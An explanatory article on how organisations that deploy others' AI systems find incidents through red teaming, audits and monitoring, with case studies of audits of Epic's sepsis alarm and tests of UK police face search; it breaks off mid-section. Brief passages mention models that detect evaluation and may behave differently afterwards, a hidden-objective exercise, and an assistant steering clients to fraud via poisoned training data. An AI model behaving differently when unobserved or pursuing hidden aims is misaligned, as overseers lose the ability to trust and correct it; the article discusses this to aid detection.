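# How organisations detect incidents in AI systems built by others: red teaming, audits and monitoring

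## Deployers, incidents and what can be seen without the builder's internals

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence did not build it. A clinic might license software that writes up its consultations, or a retailer might rent a chatbot. An organisation that uses an AI system in its own work is a deployer, and the organisation that made the system is the builder. A deployer that bought its system usually cannot inspect the model, but its staff are often the first people in a position to notice mistakes, because the mistakes affect its own patients or customers. It can look for failures by trying to break the system on purpose (red teaming), checking it against a stated standard (an audit), or continuing to watch it in real use (monitoring).

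### Who built it

The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction in different terms. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, the builder is a "provider", a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is purely personal. A "downstream provider" builds an AI model into its own system, whether it made the model or someone else did. A company can therefore be a model maker's customer and also the builder for everyone who buys from it.

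Hyperscribe, which Canvas Medical makes for clinicians, shows how one AI product can depend on several organisations. It turns the audio of a consultation into entries in the patient's electronic record. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes four steps: audio to transcript, transcript to instructions, instructions to parameters, and parameters to commands, which are the structured entries. Hyperscribe can run on any of several speech-to-text services. If a clinic finds a wrong dose in a chart, the speech service may have mistranscribed the doctor, Canvas's software may have mishandled a correct transcript, or the clinic may have configured the product badly. If the speech company rents its model from another firm, that model is a fourth possible source of the error.

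Builders can also alter a system without notifying its deployers, as *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper compares AI incidents with the risk warnings that companies file with the US securities regulator. Companies' filings had already named the kind of risk involved in 58% of incidents where the company had provided the system, but in 24% where it had only deployed it. This is weak evidence about what deployers know, because filings reflect what a company thinks investors care about, and deployers may cover AI in general warnings about defective products. But it is consistent with deployers having given little thought to the particular ways their systems fail.

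### Incidents and hazards

The most widely borrowed definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human or other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Use includes misuse, harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes an organisation's financial losses.

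An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" one of those harms. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. The OECD kept both definitions a year later in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which sets out what an incident report should contain.

An AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, might add a penicillin allergy that the patient does not have. Whether this same error is a hazard or an incident depends on what happens next. If the doctor spots the line and deletes it, it is a hazard. If the doctor signs the note, a colleague later prescribes a less suitable antibiotic because of it, and the patient is harmed, it is an incident.

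Not everyone draws the line where the OECD does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compared the definitions in use and found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes "near harm" events, so the deleted allergy might qualify. The EU's "serious incident", which triggers legal reporting duties, is narrower and requires actual harm. The OECD's split is more useful to a deployer because tests mostly find hazards, while harm to real people shows up in real use.

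### Three ways of looking

Red teaming needs a working copy of the system and a tester with a goal, such as getting a shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's address. It usually happens before launch, sometimes again afterwards, and produces a list of failures and the inputs that caused them. Because the testers stage the attacks and nobody relies on the output, the findings are nearly always hazards rather than incidents. A successful attack proves that a failure can happen, but red teamers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, so their success rate is a poor guide to how often the system fails in ordinary use.

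The bigger gap is the failures nobody thinks to test for. Sidhu and colleagues note that tests before launch check for failures someone anticipated, while real use brings new attacks and unplanned uses. Repeating a test is also less reassuring with AI than with ordinary software, because the same input can produce different outputs each time. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), that some models can detect when they are being evaluated. That raises the suspicion that such models behave differently once the test is over.

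An audit checks a set of cases, which can be test data or past records, against a stated standard and produces a rate or a verdict. It runs at a planned time. It can find hazards with either kind of case, but it can find incidents only in past records, possibly long after the harm.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations, some recorded in British and American practices and some scripted, which gave 565 notes. Twelve search passes proposed 13,678 possible errors, and a filter for importance cut these to 5,898. Two AI models from different families were then told to refute every error they defensibly could, and 618 survived. The scribes had no access to patient records, which would have supplied the identities and dates they invented. Excluding those inventions, 24.8% of notes contained an error.

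Fox and colleagues tested how much that number depends on the reviewing rules. When they changed only the instruction to the reviewer, keeping the reviewing model, the evidence and all settings fixed, the share of candidate errors that counted as verified went from 9.3% to 79.0%. The choice of reviewer also mattered. Under the same strict instruction, one model family flagged 54.8% of the sampled notes and the other flagged 27.8%. A deployer can therefore learn very little from an error rate without knowing the reviewing rules.

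Audits also go out of date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the model, the software around it or users' habits change. They want independent auditors inside the leading AI companies, and would combine periodic deep audits with continuous automated checks.

Monitoring checks a system continuously for as long as it is in use, drawing on logs, error rates and the corrections that staff make. Somebody must then sort the signals it produces into false alarms and real problems. Because people are already receiving the system's outputs, a signal may be the first sign of an incident under way, early enough to stop it from spreading, but harm may have begun before the signal appeared. Monitoring also misses problems that do not show up in anything being measured.

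*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a builder's own records to give some idea of how many incidents automatic monitors miss. It covers incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services after monitors failed to raise them, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The AI services also had more false alarms, 11.0% against 3.8%.

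That study uses "incident" in the engineering sense, which need not involve harm. Most of the cases were slow service or failed deployments, and only 14.5% were invalid outputs. But deployers have most reason to fear invalid outputs, and Chen and colleagues single them out as something that users, not monitors, often identify. Many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of cloud service, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may well have narrowed since. Even so, the gap existed at a company with full access to its own infrastructure.

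What should a deployer monitor, then? Rao and colleagues sorted the field into six categories, using three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers:

- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operational: does it keep up a consistent service across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: how do people and the system interact, and are its outputs transparent and of high quality?
- Security: where is it open to attack and misuse?
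- Compliance: does it adhere to the relevant laws, standards and guidelines?
- Large-scale impacts: does it have wide downstream effects, for instance on what NIST calls "human flourishing"?

The categories overlap, as the report states, but keeping them separate helps avoid mistaking a system that runs reliably for one that works correctly. An AI scribe can be available and fast enough to pass every operational check while it invents allergies, which is a functionality failure. Whether doctors still read the notes before signing them is a question of human factors. Human factors came up far more in the workshops than in the literature, and Rao and colleagues suspect that researchers have neglected them.

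Deployers also learn of plenty of failures from staff complaints, which can be very specific. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed comments from clinicians who had opted to use scribes from Abridge and a few other vendors. Of the safety-related comments typed into the Abridge app, 18.5% concerned wrong medication names, doses or instructions. Another 15.4% concerned the patient's history or the assessment and plan, and some of these reported conditions that the patient did not have. These percentages don't measure how often notes contain errors, since doctors don't report errors they overlook. A single complaint can reveal a harm that no monitor was looking for, but it usually takes many, collected in one place, before anyone can act on a pattern. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues for pooling users' reports for this reason.

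Journalists find other failures, often without the deployer's help. The OECD's public incident monitor draws on reputable news outlets, so it contains what the press noticed. The press takes time to notice incidents, and Allmendinger and colleagues found that the date under which a public database listed an incident was a median of 117 days after the harm began, among incidents where they could establish both dates. Builders' notices about faults and updates are another source, when builders send them.

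### What a deployer can see

How much a deployer can learn from any of this depends on what it can reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, separate three levels:

- White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its training data and the records of its development.
- Grey-box access covers what surrounds the model: logs, prompts, the documents it retrieves, the actions it takes through other software, and its settings.
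- Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and behaviour visible from outside.

The paper illustrates the levels with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses another company's AI assistant, which begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can read its own logs, the standing instructions it gave the assistant and the documents the assistant consulted, and it can replay conversations against the parts it controls. It cannot inspect the model, but the builder can, and might trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples. A regulator that arrives later sees only the harmful outputs, perhaps after the builder has updated the model. The paper derives a forensic procedure from these differences in access.

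A deployer usually has grey-box access because the system runs inside its work. It can reach the surrounding records, while the builder keeps the weights and training data as trade secrets. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call grey-box access the most common position in practice, and the one in which incidents are most often first detected. They give no count for either claim, so this is their judgement, though a plausible one, since the deployer has both the logs and the customers.

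Deployers do not automatically have grey-box access. Hyperscribe records prompts, responses, timing and model configuration when its audit logging is on. A deployer that leaves such logging off, or whose contract keeps the logs with the vendor, can see only inputs and outputs, like any outsider. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the access levels as idealised because real access is patchy. An investigator may, for example, have the logs but not the standing instructions.

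Deployers cannot find the cause of some faults even with perfect logs. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. A deployer without such samples can still establish that something is wrong, and often under what conditions, even if it never learns why.

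### Counting errors

Many bought systems score each case and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Judging such a system takes a few measures, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a company runs 1,000 invoices through fraud-detection software, and a later investigation establishes the ground truth, meaning which invoices were actually fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
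|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the software flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Even with those rates, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct, is only 40 of 135, or about 30%.

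Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower threshold might catch 45 of the 50 frauds but flag 190 honest invoices instead of 95. Sensitivity rises to 90%, specificity drops to 80%, and only 19% of the alerts are correct. Staff who find that four alerts in five are wrong may well stop reading them.

The positive predictive value also depends on how common the problem is:

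PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence, the share of real cases among all cases, is 5% in the table. At a company where only 1% of invoices are fraudulent, the same software with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones per 1,000 invoices, a positive predictive value of 7.5%. So a builder's accurate figures can still mislead a buyer whose cases differ from those in the builder's test.

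In daily use, a deployer sees only the 135 alerts, not the whole table. If it investigates each alert, it learns the positive predictive value. The 10 missed frauds are among the 865 other invoices, which nobody had reason to check. Checking a random 100 of those would find one missed fraud on average, and about three times in ten it would find none. Sensitivity, the measure that matters most for undetected harm, is therefore the hardest to estimate. The NIST report lists missing ground truth among the main barriers to monitoring, because correct answers in real use often arrive late, cost a lot or never come.

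Drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy, is also hard to interpret without ground truth. Suppose the fraud software's alerts rise from 135 to 170 per 1,000 invoices. Fraud may have doubled while the software works as before, in which case 47% of the alerts are now correct. Or fraud may be unchanged and the software may have begun to flag more legitimate invoices, in which case only 24% are correct. The company has to investigate a sample of the alerts to find out which has happened.

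## Hospitals checking a purchased sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but early sepsis is easy to confuse with other illnesses, so many American hospitals use software that warns staff about patients who may be developing it. One of the most common alarms comes from Epic Systems, which mainly sells software for electronic patient records.

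The Epic Sepsis Model uses data already in the record, such as laboratory results and medication, to score each patient from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. The hospital picks a threshold, and the software alerts a nurse or doctor when a patient's score reaches it. Version 1, which Epic released in 2018, is a logistic regression, in effect a weighted sum of the patient's data. Epic developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

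### Auditing the alarm from stored records

A company that buys fraud-detection software rarely learns about the frauds that the software missed. A hospital is better placed, because its records cover every patient, with or without an alert, and usually show later who had sepsis. It can therefore count the right and wrong alerts without seeing inside the model:

1. Take every admission in a chosen period, with the scores that the software stored.
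2. Apply a definition of sepsis to the laboratory results, cultures and prescriptions, to find out which patients had it and when it began.
3. For each patient, keep the highest score before that moment, or before discharge if the patient never had sepsis.
4. Compare those scores with the threshold and count.

This gives the sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value at one threshold. Auditors usually also report the area under the curve (AUC), which covers every threshold. Each point on the curve shows the sensitivity and the share of patients without sepsis who are wrongly flagged at one threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

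Suppose three patients with sepsis score 4, 9 and 20, and four patients without it score 1, 3, 6 and 12. There are 12 ways to pair a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't, and the patient with sepsis has the higher score in 9 of them, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect model would reach 1, and random scores would average 0.5. Because the AUC does not depend on how common sepsis is, it helps in comparing hospitals, but a hospital cannot work out from it how many of its alerts will be wrong.

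### The first audit at Michigan

Karandeep Singh chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, that role made him curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools worked or performed. Michigan Medicine had licensed Epic's sepsis model. Epic told customers that the model was highly accurate, but nobody independent had checked that claim.

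Singh and colleagues examined 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the threshold of 6, the software flagged 18% of patients but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case. If they responded to every alert, they would have had to evaluate 109 to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours.

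Staff often noticed sepsis that the alarm missed. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 missed patients received antibiotics in time anyway, which leaves about 680 who did not. The alarm flagged another 183 patients whose antibiotics were late. So roughly 870 patients with sepsis were treated late, and the alarm flagged about one in five of them. This figure is arguably more damaging than the 67%, because these are the patients for whom a hospital wants an alarm.

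The results appeared in June 2021, two and a half years after the earliest scores in the study, and the evidence had been accumulating in Michigan's records throughout that time.

Epic objected that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration", in a statement quoted in Kat Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic argued that their low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, while a higher one would suit attending doctors and nurses. It said each health system has to tune the model before using it. Epic also said that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

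The complaint about the threshold is weak. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan's hospital operations committee had chosen 6 for its real alerts and that Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have missed more than the 67% of cases already missed. It could not have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

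Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results for version 1 from 11 sites and found an AUC of 0.65. Nine of those sites were hospitals in a single study, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions at once. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

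### Scores that come after the doctor

Singh told the University of Michigan that the disagreement with Epic was over what counts as sepsis and when it starts, not over Epic's calculations. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently, and had dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict which cases clinicians will recognise as sepsis, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which rely on clinical criteria.

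Even with a better definition, doctors often act before the patient meets the criteria. Kamran and colleagues used Michigan's records again, now covering 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, and looked for the first sign that somebody suspected sepsis. They counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria. They then evaluated version 1 three times at the same threshold of 6, changing only which of its scores counted.

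| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A hospital that used the first row would conclude that it had a good alarm, but in the third row the alarm does no better than chance. Scores from after the diagnosis are useless as warnings, and scores from after the blood culture mostly add nothing to what doctors already suspect. The third row is a hard test, though, because the model also has less data about each patient.

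An alarm's measured accuracy also depends on the time window the auditor uses. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) audited version 1 of the model in Houston, where the alert is a pop-up that interrupts whoever has the patient's chart open. Alerts occurred in 7,183 of the 145,885 encounters they studied from 2023. The positive predictive value was 7.6% when an alert counted as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours, and 31.4% when it counted as correct if the patient had sepsis at any point in the stay.

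The second figure overstates the alarm's performance, because in half of the 2,253 encounters that had both an alert and sepsis, the sepsis came first. The median warning time was zero minutes. The six-hour calculation also overstates performance. It gives a sensitivity of 14.7% by counting 1,703 patients who had sepsis and an alert outside the window as patients without sepsis. Counting them as missed cases would lower the sensitivity to about 10%.

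### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaced the weighted sum with a large set of decision trees, defined sepsis by clinical criteria instead of billing codes, and let hospitals retrain the model on their own past patients. Hospitals that retrain it do a little of the builder's work, but Epic still sets the design and the list of inputs.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied version 2 across 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had retrained it locally before launch. Version 2 triggered the alerts that staff saw, while version 1 ran silently, still scoring every patient but not showing staff the scores, so the researchers could compare both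 versions on the same patients.

The new version did better than the old one at every site and threshold. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. To compare sites, the researchers found the threshold at each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
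| Sepsis incidence, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

Michigan's positive predictive value can be calculated from the other three percentages. Out of 1,000 patients, 41 have sepsis and 959 do not. The alarm flags 60% of the 41, which is about 25 patients. It correctly does not flag 83% of the 959, but wrongly flags the other 17%, which is about 163 patients. So 25 of the 188 flagged patients have sepsis, or about 13%.

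The same arithmetic explains why MetroHealth had the best AUC of the four hospitals but not the highest share of correct alerts. Oregon's model was worse at separating patients with sepsis from those without, but sepsis was over three times as common there. At Oregon's incidence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct instead of one in five. A hospital therefore can't predict from AUC alone what share of its alerts will be correct.

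In calculating Michigan's 60% sensitivity, the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour unless a blood count is available. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The alarm could give no reliable warning for any of them, so if they count as misses, the sensitivity falls to about 42%.

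Version 2 seemed less dependent on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues excluded scores generated after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Correct alarms came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the site.

The study's design may have favoured version 2. Staff saw its alerts, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of how the study recognised sepsis. This can make an alert more likely to be counted as correct, an advantage version 1 lacked because it ran silently. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, which suggests that the effect was small. They would have liked to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alarm for patient care.

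Michigan used version 1 for its alerts until it changed over in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their findings. According to Epic's figures, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### Why a threshold does not travel

If Michigan used a threshold of 35 on MetroHealth's advice, it would miss many more sepsis cases than at 14, the threshold it needs to catch 60% of them. MetroHealth would catch more than 60% of its cases with a threshold of 14, but its staff would have to deal with more false alarms.

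The alarm's results differ between hospitals partly because the scores are not comparable. A score only ranks patients, so a 35 does not mean a 35% risk of sepsis. Each site also retrains the model on its own records, so a 35 in Cleveland and a 35 in Ann Arbor come from different models. The patients differ as well. The Michigan and Oregon data came from specialist centres, where patients had more complicated illnesses and stayed longer, while the data from Emory and MetroHealth included many people who went home within hours. Length of stay probably also matters by itself, because a patient scored 93 times has more chances to cross any given threshold than one scored 11 times.

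A single threshold may not suit even one health system. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 across all 198,494 encounters, but 18 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

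The practical answer is for each hospital to validate the alarm on its own patients and set its own threshold. It can do this before anyone relies on the alarm by running it silently. Mass General Brigham ran version 2 silently for five and a half months before considering whether to use it, so alerts could not influence what doctors ordered. The researchers calculated the AUC each week and saw no drift, but the period was short, and monitoring after launch is a separate task. Wong and colleagues write that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them.

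### Which definition of sepsis

There is no single test for sepsis, so the audit's ground truth is itself a choice. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same patients and the same scores:

- Sepsis-3, the usual choice in research, looks for signs of organ failure around the time when doctors suspect an infection. Version 2 learned from this definition.
- SEP-1, the basis for reporting hospital quality in the US, combines general signs of inflammation with organ failure.
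- The Adult Sepsis Event, which the CDC designed for tracking sepsis across the population, requires a sustained course of antibiotics as well as organ failure.

| Definition | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

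The last two columns apply at a threshold that balances sensitivity and specificity. Under SEP-1, the alarm has the highest AUC and gives the longest warning, but fewer than 7% of its alerts are correct, partly because so few patients meet the SEP-1 definition of sepsis. A vendor could truthfully advertise an AUC of 0.94 while a sceptical hospital reported 0.85, because each could use a different definition. Any comparison between two studies of sepsis alarms therefore has to start with their definitions. Michigan's AUCs of 0.63 for version 1 and 0.82 for version 2 are based on different definitions, which is a good reason to prefer the comparison in which both versions scored the same patients.

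Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test using only scores from before treatment. They report no significant loss of accuracy, which is true when the cutoff is cultures or antibiotics. But with Sepsis-3, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. This exception deserves more weight than they give it, because a lactate order was the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis in nearly half of Michigan's cases in the earlier study.

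All three definitions leave out, to some degree, patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated. Wong and colleagues explain this for Sepsis-3, which counts a case only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics. An audit that uses Sepsis-3 therefore cannot count these patients among the cases the alarm missed.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

Most of these audits use only the patient's highest score from each stay. Ward staff see a stream of scores, and need to know whether an alert means that sepsis is coming soon. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated version 2 both by each patient's highest score and by each individual prediction. They studied 31,951 hospitalisations, 3.3% of them with sepsis, at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston. The model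 was running silently there, and Tufts had not retrained it.

For the patient-level evaluation, the researchers used each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or in the whole stay for patients without sepsis. The AUC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, Epic's recommended starting point, 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, or about six false alerts for each true one.

For each hour of a patient's stay, the prediction-level evaluation took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight. Measured this way, the AUC was 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

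Part of the gap arises because the first method ignores some false alerts, such as one on day two for a patient who develops sepsis on day five. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alarm, because they stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis. Selecting the score to judge under the first method also requires knowing when sepsis began, and nobody on the ward has that information.

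Other sites found a smaller gap. Dutta and colleagues, who also looked eight hours ahead, found an AUC of 0.84 for individual predictions, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve hours. Both studied locally trained models. The Tufts method may also be stricter, since it compares patients at the same hour of their stay, so a model can't raise its score by predicting more sepsis early in the stay, when most cases appear. For both reasons, 0.62 probably understates how well the model performs at a hospital that has retrained it. But false alerts were common even with local training. At the four sites that used it, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within twelve hours.

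Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. They acknowledge that this produces fewer alerts without making them more accurate. At Tufts, simulated silencing lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because a false alarm early in the stay silences the alert that would have come just before the sepsis. A hospital that plans to silence alerts should therefore audit the alarm with silencing switched on.

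### What the scores leave open

Stored scores can show that the model errs, and for which patients, but they give only indirect evidence of why. The Michigan researchers suspected that version 1 had picked up doctors' suspicions from their orders, which was plausible because antibiotics were among the model's inputs. To test this from outside, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and put it through the same comparison. When they excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment, the simple model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So having less data explains some of the drop in Epic's model, and reliance on doctors' behaviour may explain the rest. They could not confirm this by retraining Epic's model without the antibiotics, because only the builder could do that.

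An audit of scores also cannot show whether the alerts help patients. An accurate alert has no effect if the nurse ignores it or the doctor has already started treatment, and a mediocre alarm could still do some good if it makes staff look again at the right patient. To find out, a hospital would have to compare patients treated with and without the alerts, preferably assigning them at random.

There is little evidence of that kind. Epic (2021) publicised an independent study in which its alarm led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Another study, which Dutta and colleagues discuss, found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after an alert went live. It compared patients before and after the launch and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alert led staff to notice and record milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if the alert had saved nobody. Kamran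 and colleagues cite a third study in which the alarm did not speed up antibiotics. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters but did not set out to measure deaths, so their results don't show whether version 2 has saved any lives.

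## British police testing a face-search system already in use

In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020, in *Bridges v South Wales Police*, that a public body using bought-in software must check for itself whether the software is biased, even if the vendor keeps the details secret. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, had challenged the force's use of cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a list of people the police were looking for.

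The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. An expert for Bridges could not tell the court whether the software was biased, because he had not seen its training data, which the manufacturer treated as confidential. The judges accepted that a company might have good commercial reasons for secrecy, but held that a public body cannot pass its duty on to a supplier. South Wales Police had never satisfied itself, through its own tests or anyone else's, that the software had no unacceptable bias by race or sex. That failure broke the law, so the judges did not have to decide whether the software was biased.

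The duty governs how a public body makes a decision, not what it decides. A force that tests a system, finds a bias and weighs it properly may still be able to keep using the system. *Bridges* therefore gives police a clear reason to look for a fault but less guidance on how to respond to one. Four years later, police had to decide what to do about a fault in a different face-search system.

### From Cognitec to the investigating officer

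The Police National Database lets British forces share intelligence, including about 19 million custody images, the photographs that police take of people they detain. Many of these people may have committed no crime, since an arrest need not lead to a charge or conviction. The German company Cognitec built FaceVACS-DBScan ID, the algorithm that runs face searches on these images. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, bought the algorithm and supplies it through the database together with the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces. Police officers use it in investigations.

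Cognitec is the builder and each force is a deployer. The Home Office is somewhere in between, because it did not make the algorithm but chose it for everyone else. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces and other agencies run about 25,000 searches a month. A search works like this:

1. An officer has a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, a doorbell or social media, and submits it as the "probe" image.
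2. The algorithm scores how similar the probe is to the custody images and returns a list of the best candidates. If there is a threshold, it leaves out any candidate that scores below it.
3. A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe by eye.
4. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and looks for other evidence.

This is a search after the event, unlike the live cameras in *Bridges*. The Home Office treats the results as intelligence rather than evidence.

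A force can see the candidates and the results of its own investigation, but it can't calculate from these how often the search goes wrong, because police often never learn who was in the picture. Hospital records, by contrast, usually show who had sepsis. If an operator rejects all the candidates, the right person may have been missing from the database, or the algorithm may have failed to find them. Measuring both kinds of error requires photographs of people whose identities are already known.

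### A test with known faces

In winter 2023, the Home Office commissioned such a test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The Home Office had added face search to the database ten years earlier and upgraded the algorithm in 2021. The test used photographs that London's Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 to evaluate NeoFace, a product of the Japanese company NEC, which also made the software in *Bridges*.

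The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that the 401 volunteers came from acting and extras agencies and from the Police Cadets, a youth organisation. They were aged 12 to 76, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and large groups of Asian, Black and white people. Each posed for custody-style photographs, and nearly all also had selfies and pictures from a phone and an ordinary digital camera, for a total of 3,914 images.

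The laboratory hid the volunteers among about 180,000 real custody images of some 116,000 other people. It balanced these too, with about 30,000 images each of Asian, Black and white women and men. It then ran two kinds of search:

- In 3,513 searches, the person in the probe also had a reference photograph in the database. A good system returns that photograph.
- In 3,914 searches, the person had no photograph in the database. A good system returns nothing, because every candidate is wrong.

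The numbers differ by 401 because one photograph of each volunteer served as the reference image in the first kind of search. The tests did not require access to the algorithm's training data or weights. The expert in *Bridges* could not judge the software without information about its training, but a test with known faces can reveal a difference between groups from inputs and outputs alone.

In the first kind of search, where the person is in the database, the algorithm with no threshold ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 cases, or 99.9%. That figure doesn't cover searches for people who aren't in the database, which return a list of other people when there is no threshold.

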